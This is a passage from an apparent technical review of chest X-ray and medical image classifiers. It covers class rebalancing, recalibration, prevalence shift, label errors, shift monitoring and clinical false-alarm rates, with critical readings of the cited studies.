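The two studies share two authors, and most of their evidence is simulated. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used ten real clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They invited the original developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class balance. Oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE lowered AUROC by 0.002, 0.004 and 0.01 respectively, and raised Brier scores by 0.029 to 0.080. These results give little reason to rebalance tabular clinical data.

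### Why an image network might be different

Unlike a logistic regression, which only fits weights to predefined predictors, a convolutional network must also learn the image features it uses to recognize a hernia, and it shares those features among all 14 findings.

Early in training, before the network can tell images apart, its best prediction for each finding is the prevalence π. With ordinary log loss, each finding's influence on a shared feature is then proportional to π × (1 − π), provided the feature separates positives from negatives equally well for every finding. In ChestX-ray14, this product is about 0.105 for pleural effusion and 0.002 for hernia, so effusion has about fifty times as much influence on what the network learns. Giving hernias extra weight would reduce that gap, but none of the studies of clinical tables tests whether this helps.

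Rebalancing has limited benefit because it adds no new hernia images. ChestX-ray14 has 227 hernia images, and 86 of them are in the official test set. Full balancing makes each of the remaining 141 count several hundred times as much as a negative, including any the labelling software got wrong. A network may memorise those images instead of learning what they have in common.

Scholz, Erdur and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalance-aware loss functions improve medical image classification*, offer some evidence that features do improve. They trained networks on photographs of the retina and on magnetic resonance images, combining log loss with losses built from the F1 score and a related measure. Balanced accuracy rose by up to 12%, and images from the rare classes formed tighter clusters in the network's features. The clusters are consistent with better features, but they were judged by eye. Balanced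 accuracy depends on where the decision boundary lies, so moving the boundary alone might have produced much of the gain.

### Experiments on images

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, compared five methods for handling imbalance with plain training, using tables, text and images. The images were bone X-rays from the public MURA collection, which they reduced to one abnormal study for every five normal ones. They trained two networks, DenseNet-169 and the newer DINOv2, five times with each method, and chose every threshold on separate validation data. One method, direct F1 optimisation, trains the network on a smooth approximation of the F1 score.

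| Training method | DenseNet-169 AUROC | DenseNet-169 F1 | DINOv2 AUROC | DINOv2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.859 | 0.725 |
| Oversampling | 0.861 | 0.755 | 0.858 | 0.722 |
| Class weights | 0.862 | 0.741 | 0.860 | 0.727 |
| Undersampling | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.849 | 0.714 |
| Direct F1 optimisation | 0.861 | 0.734 | 0.825 | 0.733 |

Chen and colleagues' image results don't support their conclusion that oversampling and class weights consistently helped powerful models. The largest gain in AUROC is 0.001, and oversampling raised DenseNet-169's F1 by 0.005, which is less than the variation between runs (0.014).

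The better evidence for their conclusion comes from text classification. When the language model BERT was trained to find sentences about drug side effects, oversampling raised its F1 score from 0.743 to 0.780 but lowered its AUROC from 0.970 to 0.953. The model therefore got better near one threshold but worse at ranking overall.

In the bone X-ray results for DenseNet-169 with plain training, the reported sensitivity of 0.644, specificity of 0.933 and precision of 0.898 are consistent only if about 48% of the test studies were abnormal. At the stated ratio of one to five, precision would be about 0.66. This matters little for AUROC, but it means the F1 scores come from a test set with a very different class balance from the data used to set the thresholds. The experiment also covered only one fairly common label and did not measure calibration, so it is weak evidence about hernias.

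Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2022), in *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*, measured calibration on chest X-rays. They trained a VGG-16 network to detect tuberculosis, using 226 normal images and between 45 and 226 tuberculosis images, and tested it on 100 of each. With 45 tuberculosis images in training, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.324, and the network detected none of the 100 tuberculosis cases at a 50% threshold. The best of three recalibration methods lowered the ECE to 0.079 and raised accuracy from 50% to 60.5%.

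Moving the threshold worked about as well as recalibrating. The original scores gave an accuracy of 63.5% with a threshold of 0.16, compared with 64% for the recalibrated scores at their own best threshold.

Tuberculosis made up 17% of the training images and 50% of the test images, so even a network with perfect probabilities for its training population would have understated the risk in the test set. The results therefore don't show that imbalanced training harms calibration. The smaller training sets also contained fewer positives, which by itself could explain why AUPRC was 0.65 with 45 positives and 0.89 with 226. Rajaraman and colleagues don't state which images they used to fit the recalibration. If they used the test images, the reported improvement in ECE is too large.

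### Long-tailed chest X-ray training

The most encouraging result for rebalancing comes from an entry to CXR-LT 2026. Sulake (2026), in *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 network with several losses on about 143,000 radiographs with 30 labels. One of them, LDAM-DRW, demands a larger margin for rarer findings and switches on class weights after 60% of the training. Sulake also tried freezing the network afterwards and retraining only its last layer on balanced samples:

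| Training method | Average precision | AUROC | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log loss | 0.325 | 0.841 | 0.888 |
| Asymmetric loss | 0.067 | 0.560 | 0.953 |
| LDAM-DRW | 0.424 | 0.844 | 0.558 |
| LDAM-DRW, last layer retrained | 0.430 | 0.883 | 0.830 |

A rise of 0.10 in average precision is large, and moving a threshold can't produce it. It suggests that, for some rare findings, the network ranked images better near the top of the list. But Sulake reports only one figure per method, with no measure of variation, and compares LDAM-DRW with plain training on only one of the seven architectures. The full results also contain two rows for different architectures that are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

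The ECE column is not usable. According to Sulake, the network with asymmetric loss gave nearly every finding a probability close to zero, so its true ECE should be roughly the average prevalence, well under 0.2. The reported 0.953 suggests that ECE was calculated by comparing confidence in "no" with the share of positives, as the challenge organisers may also have done. In that case, a lower reported ECE could mean worse calibration, and LDAM-DRW may have pushed correct low probabilities towards 50%.

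The failure of asymmetric loss is also puzzling. Sulake attributes it to settings that suppress learning from positives, but those settings (γ = 0 for positives and 4 for negatives) reduce only the loss from negatives. Yet the third- and fourth-placed teams in the overview by Dong and colleagues both used this loss.

The same overview lists a rebalancing strategy for five of the top six teams. It lists none for the runner-up, whose AUROC of 0.919 was close to the winner's 0.926. Dong and colleagues conclude that reweighting and resampling remain insufficient, since every team did worse on rare findings. The leaderboard can't show whether these methods helped at all, because the teams also differed in architecture, image size and pretraining.

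The comparison by Seelaboyina and Khan is therefore the most informative of the chest X-ray comparisons that report both ranking and believable calibration. The model trained with extra weight on positives had an AUROC 0.003 higher and an ECE almost thirty times as large. The two training recipes also differed in other ways, and averaging over 14 findings could hide a gain on a single finding such as hernia.

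### Undoing the damage

If a developer knows the weight w, subtracting log(w) from the log odds should restore the probabilities. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* proposes a correction of this kind for models trained on artificially balanced data. Without the correction, these models were very poorly calibrated in simulations and in data from a large stroke trial.

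Estimating the shift from data is safer, because real models don't minimise their loss perfectly. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted only the intercept on the original, imbalanced training data. This moved the median calibration intercept, which had been as low as −4.5, to between −0.07 and 0.03 in nearly all scenarios.

Adjusting the intercept doesn't correct the spread of the predicted probabilities. In simulations with an event rate of 2%, Carriero and colleagues found that logistic regression had a calibration slope of 0.90 on the original data, 0.72 after oversampling and 0.54 after undersampling. The slope for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, fell from 0.84 to 0.25 after oversampling, so its predictions were far too extreme. They report that recalibration often failed to restore calibration, but their method adjusted only the intercept, so it could not have changed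 the slope. Fitting a slope as well would have corrected some of the miscalibration.

Oversampling one finding in chest X-ray data also changes the effective prevalence of others, because it repeats whole images. Repeating images with hernia, for example, also repeats those patients' other findings, and the size of each change depends on which findings occur together. Class weights avoid this problem because developers can set them separately for each finding. After oversampling, the practical remedy is to recalibrate the predictions for each finding on patients whose images have not been resampled.

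For focal loss, multiplying the log odds by about 2.7 should correct the predicted risks, at least when γ = 2, but subtracting a constant won't. Asymmetric loss is harder to reverse for rare findings. In the earlier table, it turns true risks of 0.2% and 1% into scores of 25% and 32%, so a small random error in the score becomes a large error in the corrected risk.

Recalibration also requires positive cases. With 20 in the recalibration set, a new intercept is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 in the odds, which is imprecise but far better than being off by a factor of 99. Fitting a slope or a flexible curve requires many more positive cases. Training without rebalancing avoids most of this work, so, as van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue, rebalancing followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if it improves the ranking.

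### An experiment that would settle it

In 2021, Mosquera and colleagues listed weighted losses and enriched sampling as future work on their chest X-ray classifiers. A decisive experiment would train one architecture on the same patients several times with each of four methods: plain log loss, class weights, oversampling and focal loss. It would recalibrate every version on the same untouched patients, then compare AUROC, average precision and log loss for each finding at natural prevalence. Recalibration would remove the false prevalence introduced by rebalancing, so any remaining difference in log loss would come mostly from ranking.

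The researchers could test the argument about features directly by freezing all but the last layer of the network trained on rebalanced data, then refitting that layer on the original data. If this version ranked hernias better than a network trained only on the original data, the rebalanced training must have produced better features. If the two ranked hernias equally well, rebalancing would have had no benefit beyond what a lower threshold could provide.

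The main obstacle is the small number of rare cases. With 200 positives, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.90 is about 0.015, and comparing two models on the same images only partly reduces the uncertainty. Detecting an AUROC gain of 0.01 on hernia would probably take several hundred hernia images in the test set alone, more than all of ChestX-ray14 contains.

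## Whether test results carry over to a clinic with a different prevalence

A hospital considering a chest X-ray classifier usually has test results only from other hospitals' patients. If the finding is rarer among its own patients but looks the same on their radiographs, the hospital can correct the classifier's probabilities with a formula. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on many kinds of medical image in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, and it worked well. But they changed only the prevalence, and real hospitals also differ in their patients, equipment and labels.

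### Correcting 30 classifiers for a new prevalence

Godau and colleagues trained neural networks on 30 public classification tasks with two to eight classes each. The images included X-rays, MRI scans, endoscopy images and photographs of the retina. For each task, they set aside 30% of the images to represent the clinic. From these they drew subsets in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as common as the rarest, and compared the results with those on a test set in which all classes were equally common.

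Their procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the prevalence at the clinic from medical records, epidemiological research or the clinic's own images. Check that the disease causes the appearance of the image, as the correction assumes.
2. Recalibrate the network by fitting a slope and an offset to its log odds, with each class weighted by its prevalence at the clinic.
3. Measure performance by expected cost, the average cost of errors, using the clinic's prevalence.
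4. For each image, choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. If all errors cost the same, this is the most probable class.
5. Test the result on data from the clinic.

In step 2, each class's weight is its share at the clinic divided by its share in the recalibration images. If half of those images show a pneumothorax but 1% of the clinic's do, positives get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and negatives 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A negative then counts 99 times as much as a positive, which lowers the log odds by 4.60, as the formula of Saerens and colleagues does. The fitted slope also corrects the spread of the probabilities, which that formula does not.

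Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method, fits only a slope. With two classes, it divides every log odds by the same number. An image with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0, so it stays at 50% whatever that number is. If the classes were equally common in the development data and negatives are ten times as common as positives at the clinic, the correct probability for this image is 1/11, or about 9%. In the experiments, temperature scaling alone failed as the classes became more unequal, while the slope, offset and weights together kept the calibration error close to zero. This was still true when the researchers added random errors to the prevalences.

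Recalibration also improved decisions, reducing errors by about 25% on average, with all errors weighted equally.

Other measures changed a great deal between the balanced test set and the clinic subsets. These are the largest changes, with the Matthews correlation being the correlation between predicted and true classes:

| Measure | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
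| F1 score | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.32 | 0.27 |

A network that had learned nothing could produce the 0.41 change in accuracy. With two equally common classes, it would be right half of the time. At a ratio of 10 to 1, recalibration would make it always choose the common class, so it would be right 91% of the time. Because step 3 uses the clinic's prevalence, expected cost avoids this problem, and it reliably predicted performance at the clinic.

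Few researchers take these steps. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

However, the experiments cover a fairly narrow range. A ratio of 10 to 1 is a prevalence of 9%, while hernia in ChestX-ray14 has a prevalence of 0.2%, a ratio of 499 to 1. A more serious limitation is that the "clinic" images came from the same datasets as the training images, so by design the two sets had similar images within each class. Godau and colleagues acknowledge setting aside changes in patients and equipment, and they call the fifth step indispensable.

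### How the case mix changes AUROC

Prevalence seldom changes alone. An emergency department may see more large pneumothoraces than a screening programme does, and more patients with other lung diseases.

Suppose that a classifier gives large pneumothoraces an average score of 2.5 and small ones 1.0. Among radiographs without a pneumothorax, it gives healthy lungs an average of 0 and lungs with another disease 0.8. The scores in each group are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.96 for large pneumothoraces against healthy lungs, but only 0.56 for small ones against diseased lungs. The overall AUROC is an average over all such pairings, weighted by how common each is. With a threshold of 0.97, four groups of patients give these results:

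| Radiographs with a pneumothorax | Radiographs without one | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% large | All healthy | 81% | 83% | 0.90 |
| 30% large | All healthy | 64% | 83% | 0.82 |
| 70% large | Half with another disease | 81% | 70% | 0.84 |
| 30% large | Half with another disease | 64% | 70% | 0.74 |

Pneumothorax could be equally common in all four groups, in which case correcting for prevalence would not remove the differences between their results. At a clinic with lower prevalence, AUROC can fall if the positive patients have milder disease, or rise if the negative patients are healthier.

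Wang and colleagues, who matched patients in MIMIC-CXR by their medical histories, found a similar pattern in real data. They used language models to convert discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays into numbers, then trained classifiers to predict each X-ray label from those numbers alone. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.75 for edema, 0.71 for pneumothorax, and only 0.59 for pneumonia.

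The researchers then tested an image classifier on patients with different predicted risks. For edema, its AUROC was 0.90 in the quarter of images with the lowest prior risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest. For atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), the corresponding values were 0.83 and 0.74. A simpler comparison gave a similar result for atelectasis, with an AUROC of 0.83 when earlier summaries did not mention the condition and 0.76 when they did.

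Sensitivity and specificity changed too. With the same threshold for all patients, sensitivity was higher and specificity lower in high-risk patients, because the classifier generally gave them higher scores. A clinic with low-risk patients that used this threshold would therefore get fewer false alarms per healthy patient but miss a larger share of cases. The PPV formula doesn't account for these changes if it uses the original hospital's sensitivity and specificity.

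Wang and colleagues also reweighted the test images so that a patient's history no longer predicted the label. The weight of an image is

w = P(label) / P(label given the patient's history)

If 10% of all patients have a finding, a positive patient with a prior risk of 2% gets a weight of 0.10/0.02 = 5, and one with a prior risk of 40% gets 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so unexpected cases count more. AUROC fell for all 13 labels, and the drop was statistically significant for six. The text classifiers were relatively well calibrated for these six, so poor estimates of prior risk may have hidden some of the effect for the others.

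The classifier may use visible signs of a patient's history that are unrelated to the finding, or radiographs of high-risk patients without the finding may be harder to tell from positive ones. Wang and colleagues don't determine which explanation is right. Either way, the classifier scores negatives from high-risk patients differently from negatives from low-risk patients, while the prevalence correction assumes it scores them the same. The study covers only patients with earlier admissions to one Boston hospital, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

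### Estimating the prevalence without labels

A change in case mix also makes it harder to estimate the clinic's prevalence, which is the first step of the procedure. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), a later journal article that also uses 30 medical tasks, reports that developers can estimate prevalence accurately from data, without local labels.

One way to do this starts from the share of radiographs that the classifier flags:

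share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The hospital knows the share flagged, so it can solve for the prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The invented classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 16.6% at its threshold of 0.97. At 1% prevalence it flags 17.2% of radiographs, and the formula correctly returns a prevalence of 1%. But if the false positive rate at the new clinic is 17.6%, one percentage point higher, the formula returns 2.6%. At a true prevalence of 20%, the same change would give 21%, a much smaller relative error, so the method is more sensitive to such changes when the finding is rare.

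Larger changes in case mix produce much larger errors. Suppose that half of the clinic's negatives have another lung disease and score 0.8 higher on average, while the positives are the same as before. The formula then estimates a prevalence of 22% when the true figure is 1%. If the clinic adjusted its predicted probabilities to a prevalence of 22%, they would be far too high.

Repeating the calculation at other thresholds can reveal the problem without any labels. With a threshold of 2.0, the same formula gives 12%. If only the prevalence had changed, the estimates would agree apart from chance, so a gap between 22% and 12% is a warning. Agreement would be weaker evidence that only the prevalence had changed, because if the clinic had many patients with another disease whose scores were just like those of pneumothorax, every threshold would give the same wrong prevalence.

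### Moving between public datasets

Rafferty and Rajan tested how well classifiers transfer between hospitals. They trained seven network architectures separately on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and the Spanish dataset PadChest, then tested each network on all four. They used only images taken from back to front and averaged the results over six labels, including one for images with no finding. For the architecture DenseNet161, AUROC was:

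| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| PadChest | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The MIMIC-CXR network ranked images from the other three datasets no better than chance. The datasets must therefore have differed in more than prevalence, because a difference in prevalence alone would have left each network's AUROC about the same on all four.

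These drops are unusually large. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested a public network trained on MIMIC-CXR with images from ChestX-ray14. The network's AUROC over five findings was 0.71, compared with 0.48 for Rafferty and Rajan's. In *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* (2019), training on ChestX-ray14 lowered the average AUROC by 0.12 on CheXpert, 0.08 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.04 on PadChest.

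AUROCs also varied widely between architectures, from 0.49 to 0.86 for networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest. Rafferty and Rajan trained each architecture only once per dataset. Part of the fall to chance may therefore come from how they trained the networks or prepared the images. A loss of around 0.1 seems more typical.

Rafferty and Rajan found that AUPRC fell more than AUROC, and took this as a sign that moving to a new dataset mainly harms calibration and the detection of positives. But AUPRC doesn't measure calibration, and it depends on prevalence, which varied greatly between their test sets. After their preprocessing, pneumothorax appeared in about 10% of the CheXpert images and 0.2% of the PadChest images.

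The results at fixed thresholds are better evidence of wrong scores. A ResNet50 network trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1% on MIMIC-CXR, which means it flagged almost every image. Its AUROC there was 0.66, so its ranking still contained some information. A new threshold could use that information, but it could not raise the AUROC back to the 0.91 that the network had achieved on ChestX-ray14.

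A change in imaging equipment can lower AUROC even when the patients stay the same. In *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021) used smartphones to photograph MIMIC-CXR radiographs displayed on computer screens. A network trained on the original digital images had an average AUROC of 0.86 on digital images and 0.77 on the photographs. Retraining it on digitally altered images raised its average AUROC on the photographs to 0.84. The title calls this "recalibration", but adjusting the scores without changing their order would have left AUROC unchanged.

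*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tries to predict such losses by simulating images from another scanner or another group of patients. For chest X-rays, the simulated and real changes in average precision had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional method. The rank correlation was only 0.49, so the method was less reliable for ranking individual changes. Scanner changes had larger and more predictable effects than demographic changes.

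Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of the four datasets an image came from. It was correct for 98.5% of images on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Images within a class therefore differ between hospitals, but not every difference necessarily matters. For example, a text marker in the corner of a radiograph may have no effect on a pneumothorax score.

### Monitoring without labels

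Badea and colleagues studied how to tell harmful differences from harmless ones. Hospitals rarely have reliable labels for new radiographs immediately, so some monitoring systems check for changes in the images or the model's outputs. The researchers tested two public chest X-ray networks on images altered by ten types of change, such as blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each. One monitor compared the networks' internal features with those of normal images, and another compared the log odds for five findings.

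The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To find out whether alarms meant harm, the researchers then changed the internal features only in directions that the last layer ignores, so the networks' outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. The feature monitor still raised an alarm in all six of these tests, while the output monitor raised none. The feature monitor can therefore correctly detect a change that has no effect on any patient's score.

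No signal was best for every kind of harm. The change in the average stated probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, with an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average loss. For losses in AUROC, however, the change in average probability was less accurate than guessing the average, and a measure based on internal features did best. A hospital therefore needs to decide which kind of failure it wants to detect before it chooses a monitor.

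The study did not test changes in prevalence, which would make its most successful signal, the average stated probability, harder to interpret. If more patients have a pneumothorax, the average should rise even though the images within each class are the same. A new scanner that inflates the scores would also raise it. Only the first change calls for a prevalence correction, so a hospital that monitored the average alone could choose the wrong remedy.

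*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) aims to identify whether the prevalence, the images, or both have changed by combining a model's outputs with features from a separately trained network.

### What label errors do at low prevalence

Test results also depend on who or what labelled the images. Suppose that labelling software marks 90% of radiographs with a finding as positive and 99% of those without it as negative. At 1% prevalence, 100 of every 10,000 radiographs have the finding. The software labels 90 of these as positive, along with 99 of the other 9,900, so only 90 of its 189 positive labels (48%) are correct.

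Even a perfect detector would score badly against these labels. It would rank all 100 true cases above every other image, but 99 of the 189 images labelled positive are actually negative. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the image, those 99 would rank above a random negative only half the time. The measured AUROC would therefore be about 0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.74.

More generally, let a be the share of positive labels that are correct and b the share of negative labels that are wrong. With errors that are independent of the image,

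measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With the same labelling software, the results at different prevalences are:

| Prevalence | Positive labels that are correct | Measured AUROC of a perfect detector | Measured AUROC when the true value is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 48% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.2% | 15% | 0.58 | 0.56 |

AUROC depends on prevalence when the labels contain errors. The same classifier would appear to get worse as the finding became rarer, even if the images within each class and the labeling software's error rates stayed the same.

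Label errors also distort other measures. At 1% prevalence, the perfect detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 48%, because it would not flag 99 of the 189 labeled positives. A model with correct probabilities would predict 100 cases, compared with 189 in the labels. Recalibrating it to those labels would almost double its predicted total and make its probabilities wrong.

Real label errors are probably not independent of the image. In ChestX-ray14, 2.1% of images are labeled positive for edema. If the software had the error rates above and its errors were independent of the image, even a perfect detector could reach an AUROC of only about 0.76 on those labels. But Mosquera and colleagues trained a network that reached 0.91. So either the software makes fewer false positive errors for edema, or its errors are partly predictable from the image.

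Predictable labeling errors can make a classifier look better than it is. Radiologists often write "no evidence of pneumonia" when a doctor suspected pneumonia but the X-ray doesn't show it, and software that misses the "no" will label those patients as positive. If their X-rays have features in common, such as signs of another illness, a network trained on these labels can learn to reproduce the mistake. If the same software labeled the test set, those mistakes would be counted as correct.

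### How often radiologists agree with the public labels

Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images for each of six labels. The two radiologists agreed with the labels this often:

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% and 80% | 85% and 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80% and 95% | 50% and 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% and 70% | 70% and 65% |
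| Pneumonia | 45% and 40% | 35% and 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% and 40% | 20% and 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% and 30% | 30% and 40% |
| All images | 52% and 59% | 49% and 50% |

For the five abnormalities, these percentages estimate what share of positive labels are correct. They don't measure how many cases the labels miss, and measuring that would require checking many more images with negative labels. Each label's percentage also comes from only 20 images.

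The low agreement for lung cancer may partly reflect a change in the label's name. The original label in both datasets is "lung lesion", which Rafferty and Rajan treated as lung cancer. A radiologist could reasonably reject "cancer" for an image that does show a lesion.

The labelling software seems responsible for many of the other errors. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 images, and the original report supported the radiologist's alternative in 64 of them. But images can also be ambiguous. The two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images in each dataset, and in most of these cases one accepted the label while the other saw no abnormality or could not make it out.

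Using experts instead of software doesn't entirely remove the problem, because experts reach different conclusions from a report than from an image. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) studied 650 examinations from Cambridge, England. Two radiologists labelled the images and the reports separately, without seeing one while labelling the other. A report can reflect the patient's history and the reason for the examination, which the image does not show.

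Switching between the two sets of labels changed the classifiers' AUROCs and their ranking. For some findings, the best model under one set performed poorly under the other. A hospital therefore needs to know which kind of label was used to compute a published AUROC. If it wants software to detect what is visible on the image, it may choose the wrong model by relying on AUROCs computed with labels from reports.

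### When a formula is enough

The prevalence formula is most reliable when researchers changed the prevalence themselves, as Rajpurkar and colleagues did by assembling a test set rich in rare findings. If the positives are a random sample of the hospital's positives, and the negatives a random sample of its negatives, the researchers only need to put the hospital's real prevalence into the formula to get PPV, expected loss or corrected probabilities. Sampling error remains, but more data of the same kind would reduce it.

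A formula may also be good enough when the prevalence changes over time at one hospital but the scanners, referral rules and labels stay the same. Godau and colleagues mention the season as a common cause of such changes. The hospital should still check whether the severity of cases has changed, because a winter with more pneumonia might also bring more advanced pneumonia, which would change sensitivity too.

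For a different hospital, a new scanner or a new group of patients, the formula is only a starting point. The hospital needs its own reliably labeled radiographs, with labels preferably from radiologists rather than software if the finding is rare. At 1% prevalence, even labels with 99% specificity would be too inaccurate to set the offset, because they would nearly double the apparent number of cases.

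The hospital can use local labels to check whether a new offset is enough or the slope needs correcting too. If AUROC has fallen, neither correction will restore it, and the hospital has to find a better model or accept poorer performance.

Badea and colleagues' data show that local recalibration can correct a classifier's probabilities without improving its discrimination. On ChestX-ray14 images, the network trained on CheXpert had a Brier score of 0.193, averaged over five findings, and an AUROC of 0.733. The researchers then recalibrated each finding on 4,000 labelled images from the same dataset. On a separate sample of 2,000 images, the Brier score was 0.056 and the expected calibration error was 0.012, but the AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.732. Always predicting each finding's prevalence in ChestX-ray14 would also give a Brier score of about 0.056, so by this measure the recalibrated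 probabilities were hardly more informative than the prevalence alone.

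## What false alarms and missed patients look like in clinical use

Once a hospital sets a decision threshold, the classifier flags the radiographs that score above it. The hospital can count false alarms by following up the flagged patients. To count missed patients, the hospital also has to check those without a flag, which is far more work when a finding is rare. Studies of routine use therefore tend to reveal more about false alarms than about missed patients.

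### 209 new cancers in half a million radiographs

*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes one of the largest studies of routine use, in which AI software analysed 494,688 chest radiographs taken for any reason at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Radiologists reviewed the images, and an external panel re-examined those the software had flagged. This process selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up and led to 209 new cancer diagnoses.

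Selection therefore had a PPV of 4.9%, or about 20 patients without a new cancer for each patient with one. Its net benefit is zero at a decision threshold of about 5%. But the 4.9% is for the software and the radiologists together, and the software alone would have a much lower PPV.

An earlier programme with software from the same company, Carebot, shows the steps in between. Kvaková, Kvak and colleagues describe it in an abstract for ESR's *Research Presentation Session*, part of the European Society of Radiology's 2026 congress. It covered nine Czech hospitals in the first half of 2025 and found 54 new cancers:

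| Stage | Radiographs | Share that led to a new cancer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| All radiographs | 96,459 | 0.06% |
| Flagged by the software | 16,030 | 0.34% |
| Judged suspicious by radiologists | 837 | 6.5% |
| Referred for immediate work-up | 211 | 26% |

The software raised about 300 flags for each new cancer, and radiologists dismissed 95% of the flags as not suspicious for cancer. Counting only cancers judges the software harshly, because it flags abnormalities of every kind and many flags were presumably right about something else. Still, someone had to look at all 16,030 flags. If the software flagged the same share of radiographs in the multinational study, it produced about 82,000 flags there.

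The 211 referrals are the closest figure to a count of CT scans. Of these patients, 70 had metastases or a cancer doctors already knew about, and 38 were still waiting for a diagnosis of their nodule. Another 276 of the 837 suspicious cases were still being evaluated, so the number of new cancers could rise.

We can't measure a pathway's sensitivity if only the patients it selects are followed up. If 209 more patients in the multinational study had a cancer that was visible on the radiograph, the pathway would have missed half of the visible cancers, but only about one in 2,300 of the unselected radiographs would be a missed case. Finding such patients would require linking the radiographs to cancer registries and waiting a year or more.

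It is also unclear how many of the 209 cancers radiologists would have found without the software. Some may have been obvious on the radiograph even though nobody had diagnosed them before. Carebot and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb funded the Czech programme, which had no control group. Daniel Kvak, Carebot's chief technology officer, presented the multinational results and argued that the software allows earlier detection. Cipriano reports that 44.1% of patients with a first diagnosis of lung cancer had stage I to III disease, compared with 29.3% of patients with a known or previously treated cancer. But cancers that persist or return are often advanced, so this comparison is weak evidence for the software. A better comparison would be with new diagnoses at similar hospitals that don't use the software.

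The age figures are stronger evidence of where such software might help. Of 189 patients with a new cancer and usable data, 45.5% were younger than 55 or older than 75, so the Czech CT screening programme would not have invited them.

### Commercial tools at their default thresholds

Tests of commercial tools often compare the software with a more reliable examination, so they can also count missed cases. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested the program hChestXR on 940 consecutive eligible patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. All had a CT scan within two weeks of the radiograph, or within two days for findings that change quickly. A finding counted as present if the CT confirmed it and radiologists could also see it on the radiograph. A flag counted as correct only if the program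 marked the right place.

With the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50, the results were:

| Finding | Prevalence | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 21.0% | 84% | 63% | 10.5 |
| Consolidation or opacity | 18.3% | 77% | 49% | 15.0 |
| Atelectasis | 15.2% | 64% | 56% | 7.8 |
| Nodule or mass | 9.7% | 77% | 43% | 9.7 |
| Edema | 4.5% | 74% | 43% | 4.4 |
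| Fracture | 3.4% | 91% | 58% | 2.2 |
| Pneumothorax | 2.2% | 90% | 48% | 2.2 |

Across all seven types of finding, the program raised 540 correct flags and 487 false ones, about one false flag for every two patients. It missed 158 of the 698 findings that were present. Some of the false flags may come from confusing similar findings, such as calling atelectasis a consolidation, but a radiologist would still have to check them.

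PPV also varied widely between hospitals, which these totals don't show. For pleural effusion it ranged from 14% to 89%. The prevalence of effusion ranged from 4.3% at one Istanbul hospital to 32.9% in Sofia. Bayes' rule, applied with the overall sensitivity and specificity, gives a PPV of 22% at the Istanbul prevalence and 76% at the Sofia prevalence. Prevalence therefore explains most of the spread, and differences in sensitivity and specificity between hospitals explain the rest.

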